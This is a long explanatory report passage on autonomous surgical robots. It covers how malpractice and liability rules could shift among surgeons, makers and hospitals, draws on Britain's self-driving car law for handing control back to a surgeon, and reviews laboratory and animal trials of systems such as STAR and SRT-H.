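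Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of the Permanente Medical Group, comes much closer to recommending that in *Will generative AI robots replace surgeons?* (2025). He expects autonomous surgery in perhaps five or ten years and wants hospitals to operate at night and on weekends, "when surgeons aren't available". He would have regulators judge the robot by its clinical performance. Expert surgeons would watch recordings of operations without knowing whether a person or the AI had performed them, and regulators would approve the robot only if it consistently matched the experts' quality, safety and outcomes.

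This is a sensible test of technique, but it has two practical problems. First, the reviewers might guess which recordings show the robot, since Krieger says his robot moved more slowly and smoothly than the surgeon his team compared it with. Second, a hundred recordings will probably not include a complication that strikes one patient in five hundred, and a supervising surgeon is there to prevent such rare disasters.

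### When malpractice law requires the machine

Froomkin and colleagues explain how existing US malpractice law could take away doctors' freedom to override the machine without anyone deciding that it should. Once a machine is demonstrably better at diagnosis, a hospital that relies on people instead exposes patients to avoidable errors, and a court could call that negligent. In states where following the profession's custom is still a defence, hospitals would face this legal pressure later, after most of the specialty has adopted the machine. A high price may not prevent this. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million plus $1 million for installation, yet failing to use one would now be malpractice in many cases.

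The same logic applies to each decision. A doctor who overrules a machine with a much better record takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because if the patient does badly, the patient's lawyer will point to that record. A doctor who follows the machine into a mistake faces much less legal risk, unless the machine's answer was plainly absurd. A court may infer negligence when a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis, according to an aviation law article quoted by Froomkin and colleagues. Fear of liability could similarly discourage a surgeon from stopping a robot with a superior record.

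They regard this as a danger, mainly because it could create a closed loop in which machines make nearly all the decisions and later machines learn from the results. If the first machine consistently used a second-best treatment, the records would contain few examples of anything better, and neither the machine nor an outside observer would necessarily detect the error. They think the problem becomes far more serious when machines take over treatment as well as diagnosis.

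Froomkin and colleagues consider a rule that overriding the machine is not malpractice unless the doctor was grossly negligent, but fear that doctors would then override it too often. They prefer to define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a human doctor. Doctors who overrode the machine would still have to justify it, but the override would not automatically count as a breach. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that paying for both doctor and machine may make care unaffordable for some patients, and they describe their proposal as the least bad solution, to be revisited as the machines change.

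Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, doubts that English law would push doctors this way. Her premise that AI can outperform doctors is less speculative than it was in 2019. She cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. But she argues that negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, which an AI's better average doesn't establish. A doctor would have a duty to use or follow an AI only if an institution had endorsed it and the doctor had meaningful information about both the tool and its individual outputs.

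Learned policies would have trouble meeting that condition. Krieger's robot describes its next step in words, such as placing the first clip on the artery, but gives no reason for identifying that structure as the artery. On Berz's account, a surgeon would therefore probably have no duty to defer to such a robot, however good its record. Her argument defends a surgeon who overrides the robot on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't show that the override is good for the patient.

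### Leaving the choice to patients

Surgeons stand to benefit from rules that require a surgeon. *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026), the Cato Institute's argument for patient choice, responds to a *JAMA Surgery* commentary that urged surgeons to lead the governance of operating-room AI. The commentary warned that US and European rules don't define "human oversight" for situations where people must decide in seconds. Singer accepts this, but thinks that giving surgeons the authority would only replace one set of insiders with another. He compares surgeon-led governance to laws that restrict what nurse practitioners may do, often with little evidence of benefit to patients, and to laws that let established hospitals block new competitors.

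Singer proposes replacing a central gatekeeper with a system that assigns liability according to control. Manufacturers would be liable for defects in the systems they design, train and update, and clinicians for the decisions they actually control. Manufacturers would have to disclose what their systems can't do, and outcomes and failures would be public. Specialty societies and private evaluators could certify robots, but none would have a monopoly or the power to keep a product from patients.

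Singer's scheme would presumably let a patient choose a robot that operates unsupervised, though he doesn't say that robots should operate that way. His warning about professional self-interest is fair, and it is a good reason not to let surgeons alone decide when surgeons are necessary. Public data on outcomes are a weaker safeguard than he suggests, because they exist only after other patients have taken the risk, and someone with a ruptured appendix has no time to compare them. "Control" is also hard to apply to a surgeon who isn't moving the instruments but could have stopped them.

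### Better on average

A robot with a better overall record can still be worse for some patients. Berz warns that average gains can hide systematic harm to minority groups. In surgery, such a group might be patients with an unusual artery or scarring from an earlier operation. The obvious remedy is to keep surgeons for those patients and relax supervision for the rest. Froomkin and colleagues consider a similar approach for diagnosis, but note that finding the cases where humans still do better would probably take careful review by people outside the system.

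Sorting patients beforehand also won't catch a problem that appears only during the operation. For that, Dupont says, the robot "needs to recognize when it's out of its depth", which he describes as still a research topic. Until robots can do this reliably, a surgeon has to watch even the operations expected to be easy, in case one turns out to be hard.

A surgeon standing by is of little use if they have lost the skill to take over, and surgeons keep that skill and pass it on by operating. Froomkin and colleagues note that critics already blame robotic surgery for a loss of skill among trainees. The robots also depend on expert surgeons, since Krieger's robot learned by imitating them and Pearl's would too. If fewer surgeons operated, engineers would have fewer demonstrations for teaching robots a new procedure.

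Froomkin and colleagues discuss a tax on radiology machines that would fund a small corps of experts to check the machines, produce new training data and respond to emergencies. A surgical corps would be harder to justify to patients. Radiologists can practise on scans that a machine has already read, but surgeons have to practise on patients, who would receive worse care than the robot could provide once it is better than the surgeons.

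## The case for moving liability to makers and hospitals

When a robot follows a learned policy, the surgeon watching it has little control over whether the patient gets hurt. The maker chose the recordings used to train the policy and decides when to change the policy. The hospital bought the robot, chooses which operations it performs and decides how many people staff the room. Several legal scholars and the American Medical Association (AMA) think liability should depend on who controls these decisions, so makers and hospitals should bear more of it as surgeons make fewer of the decisions.

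The case for moving liability to makers and hospitals rests partly on prevention and partly on fairness. A maker can correct a fault in every robot it has sold, while a surgeon who loses a lawsuit can change only their own practice. Makers and hospitals also earn money from the robots and can spread the cost of rare injuries over thousands of operations.

The European Parliament resolved in 2017 that the more autonomous a system is, and the more it can learn, the more responsibility should fall on whoever oversees its training, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review of barriers to medical AI. EU law has not adopted this sliding scale. The AMA wrote in *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) that developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability" when their systems fail. It would also hold a hospital or insurer liable for requiring doctors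 to use an AI system if the requirement stops the doctors from preventing harm. The AMA represents doctors, whom patients would otherwise sue, so its support is weak evidence that liability should move to makers and hospitals.

There are five main proposals for moving the cost, and several of them can be combined.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Who gains a reason to prevent the next injury | Comparable scheme |
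|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the maker | Maker and sellers | The robot caused a preventable injury | Maker | Liability of people who keep wild animals |
| Enterprise liability | Hospital, in some versions with the maker | Negligence somewhere in the hospital, or in stricter versions only that the robot caused the injury | Hospital, and the maker if it shares the cost | Workers' compensation |
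| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays the levy | The robot caused the injury | Hardly anyone, unless the levy varies with safety | US vaccine injury programme |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, which may recover the money from others | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | The insured party, if premiums follow its record | British cover for automated vehicles |
| Indemnity contract | Maker, up to any limit in the contract | The same as in an ordinary claim against the surgeon | Maker | An AI system that diagnoses eye disease |

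### Strict liability for the maker

In *The Price of Autonomy*, Pasquale (2024) distinguishes robots that assist a surgeon from robots that replace one. His example of assistance is a surgeon-controlled instrument that sounds an alarm when it nears a tendon. If the alarm fails and the surgeon cuts the tendon, the patient could sue the maker as well as the surgeon, but would have to prove that the maker was careless. If the robot replaces the surgeon, Pasquale would make the maker, distributor and retailer strictly liable for a preventable injury.

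He is particularly concerned about patients missing from the training data. Under a negligence rule, the maker can argue that its robot does as well on average as the surgeons it replaced, which doesn't help patients from groups for whom it does badly. Strict liability removes that defence and gives the maker a financial reason to find out which patients its robot fails.

Pasquale argues in Brookings' *When medical robots fail* that a few companies dominate AI and robotics, so their customers have little leverage. Surgeons who are sued may therefore be unable to get better robots from the makers.

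Pasquale's dividing line is a bigger problem. He counts a robot as an assistant if a doctor supervises it, and possibly even if a doctor only waits nearby in case of complications. The maker of a robot that removed a whole gallbladder by itself while a surgeon watched would therefore face the more lenient rule. Pasquale notes that makers may want to keep a human involved partly to deflect liability, and under his distinction they would benefit from doing so. A better test would be whether the surgeon could realistically have prevented the injury, although courts would find that harder to decide.

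Strict liability can also make a robot more expensive to use than a surgeon who injures more patients. Suppose again that the robot injures one bile duct per thousand operations and the surgeon injures three. If each injury costs $500,000 to compensate and the maker pays for all of the robot's injuries, liability adds $500 to the cost of each robotic operation. The surgeon pays only when a patient proves negligence. If one in six injured patients proves it, liability adds $250 to the cost of each of the surgeon's operations, even though the surgeon injures three times as many people. These figures are invented, but a hospital comparing actual liability costs could see the same distortion.

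Ryan Abbott, a legal scholar whom Pasquale cites, would hold suppliers liable only for negligence once their machine is safer than a reasonable person. Pasquale thinks this suits cars better than medicine, because doctors can contribute more to guiding the technology than safety drivers in self-driving cars can. That is a reason to keep doctors involved, but it doesn't help the extra patients whom surgeons would injure. Pasquale's more useful suggestion is that the government pay the damages, or provide cheap insurance against them, where the machine's record is at least as good as existing care. He would also let legislators cap damages, and he accepts that countries short of doctors might find strict liability too harsh.

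### Enterprise liability

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises, so a patient would have to show that someone was negligent but not who. They point out that a medical AI system can perform well in one place and badly in another, which a distant maker may not notice. The hospital needs information from the developer to adapt and monitor the system. If the developer keeps that information secret, Price and Cohen would shift the liability to the developer.

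Fault-based liability would cover a botched set-up or a missed software update, but not an injury caused by a robot's learned policy when everyone had taken reasonable care. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, would cover that injury by making whoever deploys a fully autonomous system liable regardless of fault. The developer would remain liable for defects and would have to monitor the system after sale and intervene if it began to behave dangerously. Iong concedes that hospitals might respond by avoiding new technology or spending too much on monitoring. For partly autonomous systems, Iong leaves the doctor primarily liable, so the proposal may not reduce the liability of a surgeon who supervises a robot.

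Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of Medtech*, proposes common enterprise liability for medical AI that is opaque and keeps adapting. Under this rule, a court treats separate businesses as one defendant, and they divide the damages among themselves. The patient therefore does not have to trace an error through the robot's hardware, its software and the hospital's settings.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes holding makers and deployers liable for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI, including robots, whether or not anyone was at fault. He outlines a federal law modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims and award benefits from a fixed schedule, and patients would lose the right to sue under state law. Logue thinks consumers can't be expected to avoid risky AI products, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for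 using them.

He would apply this rule only where injuries are scattered and insurable. He excludes financial AI because a market crash hits all its users together. Surgical robots may not fit the rule as well as he assumes. Ordinary complications affect patients separately, but a faulty update to a learned policy could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals in the same week. Makers could limit that risk by releasing each update to a few hospitals first.

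Logue's framework isn't specific to AI, which suggests a way to deal with the $500 robot and the $250 surgeon. Making hospitals pay for every bile duct injury, whether a surgeon or a robot caused it, would be a much larger reform than a law about robots, but it would make the safer operator the cheaper one for the hospital.

### No-fault funds

Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects to strict enterprise liability on principle. In his view, injury law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account, and a patient whom nobody wronged has no claim, however badly hurt. He would compensate such patients from a fund modelled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States. An excise tax on each vaccine dose pays for that programme, and a surgical version might put a small levy on each robotic operation.

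A fund can pay patients without a long fight over blame, and it protects small makers from a ruinous judgment. But the patient still has to show that the robot caused the injury, which is often difficult because surgical patients are already ill and some complications happen with any operator. A flat levy also gives the maker of a dangerous robot no more reason to improve it than the maker of a safe one. Charging each maker according to its injury record would restore some of that incentive, though Sie does not want fear of liability to deter companies.

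Chan (2026) argues in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that the best liability rule depends on what the records can prove. If they distinguish the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and the patient's failure to follow instructions, making the AI's developer pay for its errors works well. If they don't, negligence, strict liability or even no liability may work better, depending on the case. Chan also warns that developers can design the records to protect themselves. With surgical robots, that risk is a strong argument for letting the hospital or an independent body keep the video, the instrument positions and the times when control was handed over.

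### Insurance and indemnity contracts

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes the money is bankrupt. Iong would therefore require or encourage hospitals that deploy autonomous systems to carry insurance or have the maker agree to reimburse them. The AMA wants developers to insure themselves and accept liability in their contracts with users.

Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, already advertises that it "assumes liability" for the performance of its AI. Imaging Technology News reported that the company, then called IDx, bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. The example shows that a maker can offer such terms, but surgery carries different risks. A severed bile duct is an immediate and expensive injury, whereas a missed eye disease may still be found at the next examination.

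Contracts can also move liability from makers to hospitals. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) expect makers to seek limits on what they owe a hospital, and to ask the hospital to reimburse them for harm its staff cause. One of the paper's authors, Michael Abràmoff, is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics. A large maker could press such terms on a small hospital, and a surgeon may never see the contract.

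*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes standard terms instead. These "Robo-Terms" are modelled on Incoterms, the short codes that exporters and importers use to settle who bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. A hospital buying a robot could, for example, choose a term that makes the maker responsible for the robot's movements between the surgeon's approval of a plan and the next handoff. The division of responsibility would then be clear before anyone was hurt, though not necessarily fair.

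Insurers have little data for setting prices. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, describes court cases about physical injury from AI or software as sparse and analysed just 51. Insurers know roughly what a bile duct injury costs, because surgeons have caused such injuries for decades, but they don't know how often a given robot will cause one or how many claims a single bad update might produce. Early premiums will probably be high, which would hurt small makers most and could drive some out of the market. Pasquale's publicly subsidised insurance would also help with this, preferably for a limited period and in return for data on every injury, so that private insurers could later take over.

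### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the most detailed attempt to define when a person stops being responsible for a machine and when responsibility returns. Under the Act, a car qualifies as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" by itself in the particular places and conditions for which it is assessed. Each authorised model must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes as responsible for how the vehicle drives.

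The person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge* when the self-driving feature is on and they could take control but have not. Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. The protection also covers a person who takes over after the car has created a danger, as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in that situation.

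The immunity does not excuse someone who is unfit or unqualified to drive, or who tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorised. It is also an offence to switch on the feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

The car hands back control by issuing a *transition demand*, a signal that the user-in-charge must take over within a set period. The immunity lasts until that period ends. After that, a user-in-charge who hasn't taken over can be prosecuted like any other driver, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with their inaction. In court, the defendant normally has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period hadn't ended.

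All of this concerns criminal law, and injured people claim compensation separately under a 2018 Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024), the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. A similar scheme for surgery could spare patients from waiting while the maker, hospital and surgeon argued over who was liable.

The scheme has little practical record so far. *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) reports that the Automated Vehicles Act did not bring the user-in-charge provisions into force immediately, and that the UK government was still asking for views on transition demands and insurance in December 2025. In June 2026 the government opened a consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026). It left the handover of control out of those principles and said that other rules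 would deal with it.

### A transition demand in the operating room

The Act lists five things that the rules on transition demands must try to secure, and each has a surgical equivalent.

- **The person can perceive it.** A surgeon may be looking at a console, at the patient or at a nurse, and operating rooms are full of alarms. The robot would need a distinctive sound and a message on every screen, and the rest of the team should hear it too.
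- **The period is long enough.** A driver needs to see the road. A surgeon needs to know which structures the robot has identified, what it has already clipped or cut, and why it wants help. The right length has to come from experiments on how fast surgeons resume control, and it will differ between stitching and dissecting near an artery.
- **The machine stays safe meanwhile.** A car keeps driving, but a robot should usually stop cutting. It can't simply freeze or let go, because the tissue moves as the patient breathes and an instrument may be holding a bleeding vessel shut.
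- **A second alert marks the end of the period.** In surgery, this alert should also call another surgeon.
- **The machine copes if nobody takes over.** A car can pull over. A robot would have to leave the patient stable, for instance by keeping pressure on a bleed and withdrawing its other instruments.

During a gallbladder removal, the message might read: "Take control within 30 seconds. Cannot tell the gallbladder's duct from the main bile duct. Nothing clipped or cut. Holding tissue still." The 30-second figure is a placeholder.

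The last requirement is the hardest to meet, but it is less demanding than Lee and colleagues' definition of level 4, which requires a robot to be able to finish the operation if no help comes. Here the robot only has to keep the patient safe until help arrives. If it can't do that during a particular step, it shouldn't perform that step unless a surgeon is ready to take over immediately.

The surgeon would still be responsible for choosing the patient, checking the set-up, being fit to operate and staying in the room. If the robot tore an artery and then handed control to the surgeon, a court would judge the surgeon only on what a competent surgeon could have done from that point. The surgeon would need the robot's log to prove when control changed hands, which is another reason not to leave the log with the maker.

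Surgeons might watch the robot less carefully if they were no longer liable for its mistakes, but they would still have their patients, reputations and licences to think about. The threat of a lawsuit also achieves little if a surgeon can't react in time. A chapter in *Trusting Robots* argues for limiting the surgeon's duty of care because surgeons have to rely to some degree on the robot's expertise. The British model for self-driving cars goes further and comes close to abolishing the duty while the car is driving itself, since the user-in-charge has immunity whether or not they were watching the road.

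Shielding the surgeon from liability until the robot issues a transition demand, a request for the surgeon to take over, makes sense only if the robot can reliably detect when it is in trouble. A robot that clips the wrong duct without detecting the mistake will issue no demand, and the patient's only protection is a surgeon who notices. As long as patients need that protection, the surgeon should remain liable for missing errors that a competent supervisor would have seen and had time to stop, and the maker or hospital should pay for the rest.

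## Do autonomous robots operate as well as surgeons? Laboratory and animal trials

In laboratory and animal trials, autonomous robots have matched or beaten surgeons at some parts of an operation, such as spacing stitches evenly or positioning a needle inside the eye. They have often been slower, and several needed a person to correct them or identify the stage of the operation. The trials are far too small to show how often a robot would cause a rare injury, such as a cut bile duct.

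The results are easy to misread because the trials differ widely in what the robots operated on and how much humans helped. A phantom, an artificial model of an organ, lets researchers repeat a test under controlled conditions. Tissue from a dead animal has real anatomy, but it doesn't breathe or bleed, and researchers can't find out whether it would have healed. Some widely reported operations involved no autonomy. For example, the humanoid robots that operated on pigs in July 2026 were teleoperated.

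### Sewing bowel

Krieger and Opfermann's bowel-sewing robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), dates from 2016 and follows calculated plans instead of a learned policy, so its technology is old. But its developers compared it with surgeons in more detail than most later teams have compared their own robots.

In the 2016 version of STAR, researchers put fluorescent markers along the edges of the bowel. A near-infrared camera followed the markers, a 3D camera measured the tissue, and software planned the stitches. The robot sewed them while an operator monitored each step. The bowel lay outside the body, where the team could hold it still. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016), five surgeons did the same task by open surgery, by keyhole surgery and with a teleoperated robot. STAR matched or beat the surgeons on stitch evenness, the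 pressure at which the seam leaked and the number of needle mistakes. It took 35 to 57 minutes, compared with eight minutes for open surgery.

The original paper, *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), calls the results in tissue from dead pigs and in living pigs "superior to surgery performed by expert surgeons". However, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, report that the 2016 robot completed only 57.8% of its stitches without an adjustment. The robot achieved the 2016 results with the help of a person who corrected about two stitches in five.

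The 2022 version worked through small openings in the abdomen, where the bowel moves with every breath. One arm held the sewing tool and another held the cameras. A neural network tracked the markers to detect the pause between breaths, with about 90% accuracy on images from live pigs. During a pause, the robot measured the tissue and made two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discarded any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue, and the operator chose from the rest.

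The robot then placed each stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulled the stitch tight and measured the tissue again. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 mm, the system prompted the operator to start a new plan. If the robot missed a stitch, the operator shifted the tool slightly and had the robot try again. This is level 3 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

Saeidi and colleagues compared this version with four surgeons on phantom bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. Each surgeon sewed one join with hand-held keyhole instruments and one with a da Vinci.

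| | STAR | Hand-held instruments | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins sewn | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.1 mm | 2.3 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Variation in the gap, as a share of the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Variation in stitch depth, as a share of the average | 30% | 54% | 33% |
| Average time | 55 min | 51 min | 32 min |

STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. It also sewed more evenly than the surgeons when Saeidi and colleagues divided the variation in the gaps between stitches by the average gap, a reasonable measure because closely spaced stitches naturally vary less. In millimetres, though, the gaps varied slightly less when surgeons used da Vinci (0.65 mm) than with STAR (0.8 mm). The team programmed STAR to leave 3 mm between stitches but told the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient,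 and the surgeons placed their stitches closer together. If leaks come mainly from the widest gaps, the surgeons' joins may have been just as safe. However, fluid flowed most smoothly through STAR's joins.

The team then tested STAR on four living pigs. As a control, a surgeon sewed a fifth pig's bowel by hand through keyhole openings. For the animals' safety, the operator did more than in the phantom tests, fine-tuning the robot's starting position and approving each firing of the needle. STAR needed manual adjustments for 29 of its 86 stitches, so about two-thirds were right first time. The surgeon repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches, and the difference in these rates could easily be due to chance. STAR took 62 minutes on average, including nearly 19 for planning and supervision, while the surgeon took about 26.

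All five pigs lived through the week of follow-up, and their wounds healed similarly. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, but their measurements only partly support this. When they tested the healed bowel under pressure, two of STAR's joins and the surgeon's join held at 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure they applied. STAR's other two joins gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. With only one control animal, nobody can tell whether a surgeon's joins would have varied as much.

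The STAR results therefore provide some evidence that a robot can sew more consistently than a surgeon, but very little that it could do so unsupervised. When correcting a stitch in the pigs, the operator moved the needle by almost 4 mm on average, and once by about 8 mm. An uncorrected error of that size could leave a hole in the bowel.

### Clipping and cutting

STAR's engineers had to decide in advance what the robot should measure and how it should respond. Krieger's later gallbladder robot learned from demonstrations instead. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, describes the robot's two learned policies, one that plans in words and one that moves the arms.

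The high-level policy uses the camera images to produce a task instruction, such as placing a clip on the artery, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It selects one of the two and passes only that one to the low-level policy, which turns it into movements. If the gripper misses, the high-level policy can switch to a correction and then return to the task.

To teach the robot to recover, the researchers deliberately put it into bad positions, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and recorded a person correcting it. They kept these recordings separate from the ordinary ones so that the low-level policy would learn when to use each kind of movement. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the training set had about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders.

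The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs that it had not seen in training. It clipped and cut the duct and the artery in all eight without human intervention. According to The Robot Report, each procedure involved 17 tasks, and the robot took longer than a surgeon but achieved comparable results. The robot also worked when researchers changed its starting position or added a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

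The robot made many small mistakes. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure. In one recording on the project's website, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the high-level policy redirects it to one. The robot's ability to recover is encouraging because it reduces the need for help, but it also makes supervision harder. A surgeon watching the clip applier approach both tubes has to guess whether the robot will correct itself or clip the wrong thing.

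The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery but did not perform a full operation, contrary to the ZME Science headline. The trial left out the dissection that exposes the duct and artery beforehand and the separation of the gallbladder from the liver afterwards. In the 54 operations analysed in *Quantifying surgical complexity*, surgeons took about 14 minutes on average for the dissection and 10 minutes for the separation. The dissection matters most for safety because that is when a surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own. The robot had to tell the duct from the artery, but only once both were in view.

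Other researchers have worked on the missing steps. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one arm grips and stretches the gallbladder while the other cuts it away from the liver. Software redraws the boundary between the two organs after each round of cutting, because the tissue changes shape and appearance. In tests on livers from dead pigs, the researchers found that the system made the dissection more precise and consistent.

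Joining such steps into one operation is harder than doing each one well, because the chances of failure add up. If a robot succeeds at each of 17 tasks 99% of the time and never recovers from a failure, it completes all 17 in only 84% of operations. To fail in no more than three operations per thousand, it would have to succeed at each task about 99.98% of the time. This is why Kim and colleagues put so much effort into recovering from failures. But recovery doesn't help with irreversible mistakes, such as a cut through the main bile duct.

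### Learned policies in living animals

In 2025, Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) tested a learned system in a live animal. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* explains that they trained the system's skills in simulation and then transferred them to a real robot. Simulation lets a robot practise by trial and error, which it could never do on patients. The system combines software that interprets the camera image, a policy that decides how to move, and a controller that carries out the movement precisely.

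According to CUHK, the robot held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in the live animal. These are mostly an assistant's jobs, and Krieger expected holding tissue to be among the first functions that hospitals automate. Clipping a blood vessel is riskier, although the robot did not have to complete a whole sequence of steps to do it.

*An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) describes a similar robotic assistant. A learned policy controls one instrument, which grips the bowel and pulls it aside, while a person controls another. The policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts.

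Companies have announced more ambitious operations but given less detail. On 24 December 2025 the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot had its Toumai robot operate on a 30 kg pig. According to the company's account in *医疗机器人产业资讯* (2026), Shanghai Jiao Tong University's newsletter on the medical robot industry, one model made the decisions and another carried them out, much as in SRT-H, and the robot clipped and cut the bile duct by itself. It succeeded at 88% of the steps on the first attempt, then corrected itself and finished, according to Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026).

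Toumai's operation shows that a learned policy can clip and cut a duct in a living animal. A trial in one pig is too small to show how reliably it does so, and the company's account includes no comparison with a surgeon. The 88% is also hard to interpret without knowing which steps failed, because a misplaced cut may do far more harm than a missed grasp.

### Three rabbit appendectomies

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of a learned policy cutting tissue in living animals. The team used the policy to try to remove the appendix from four rabbits and succeeded in three. Several members of the team work for Rosota, a company in Seoul.

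Yee and colleagues' main innovation was their method of collecting training data. Most keyhole surgery uses hand-held instruments and leaves only a video record. The team attached a small sensor unit to the shaft of each of these instruments to record its angle, how far it reached into the body and whether its jaws were open. A surgeon then operated on four live rabbits in one session. After the team removed faulty recordings, 849 demonstrations remained, lasting 135 minutes in total. In most of them, the surgeon rehearsed the cut without switching on the current.

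The resulting policy uses the camera image and the positions of both instruments to generate the next 1.6 seconds of movement. It carries out the first few steps of that movement, then generates a new one from updated inputs. It also needs information about which of four phases the operation has reached: approaching the appendix with the grasper, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The policy's inputs cover only the last fifth of a second, so it can't infer the phase from what it has already done.

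A separate program was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but it failed. On a dead rabbit, it typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. In the live rabbits, it matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the control steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random. The surgeon therefore pressed a key to identify each phase. Yee and colleagues call this shared autonomy and say they do not claim full autonomy.

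The surgeon placed the instruments, compared their positions with those in the demonstrations and handed control to the policy. In three rabbits, the policy gripped and lifted the appendix, brought in the other instrument and cut through the tissue with an electric current. The surgeon could take back control at any moment but did not touch the instruments after handing over.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
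|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix removed under robot control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under robot control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the training range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
| Alive after a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth operation failed at the handoff. The surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints in an awkward position, and a safety check on the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act. A person finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller, not the policy. That is accurate, but the distinction would not matter to a patient, and a hospital would be buying the whole system, including the handoff.

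The safety features otherwise worked well. The current could flow only if the policy requested it twice in a row with the instrument's jaws closed, the system armed and an operator's safety switch engaged. While the policy was in control, the instruments strayed less than 1 mm from the points where they entered the body, against a limit of 5 mm. Every breach of that limit that day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms. The person and the policy were doing different things, so the comparison isn't fair, but the results suggest that the policy's movements were well controlled.

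Yee and colleagues did not compare the robot with a surgeon, so the trial can't show which operates better. The robot was in control for a total of 66 seconds across the successful runs. The team says that, to its knowledge, the trial was the first in which a learned policy cut living tissue with electric current. That may be wrong, because Shanghai Jiao Tong University's newsletter describes a live-animal test from January 2026 in which a robot made by the Chinese company Tuodao did much the same. One of its arms held the tissue while the other sealed and cut it with an electric hook.

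Yee and colleagues tested 31 versions of the policy in a simulator before choosing one, and these tests may have produced the most useful finding for anyone who has to approve such robots. The researchers expected the usual check, how closely a policy predicts a surgeon's recorded movements, to be an imperfect guide to safety, but it turned out to be misleading. As they let more of the vision network adapt to the training data, the policy's predictions improved steadily, while the share of simulated runs that ended with an instrument forced too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A good score on recorded operations therefore shows very little about how a robot will behave when its own movements change what it sees next.

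### Bone, kidneys and eyes

Bone seems to need learned control less than soft tissue does, since robots already mill it to a fixed plan. But Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*ArthroCut*, 2026) tried a learned policy for knee replacement because existing robots can't adapt much when something differs from the plan. They used records of 21 patients' operations to train a model that handles both images and text. The model issues short commands to move, align and cut, and the software blocks any cut that doesn't follow a valid alignment.

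On an artificial knee, the learned policy averaged 86% success over seven trials of the six standard bone cuts. That beat other learned models but is a poor result for a task in which surgeons already have accurate machines. Where a fixed plan works, developers should have to show that a learned policy's flexibility is worth the loss of predictability. The policy's commands are readable, however, so a surgeon could in principle check each one before the saw moves.

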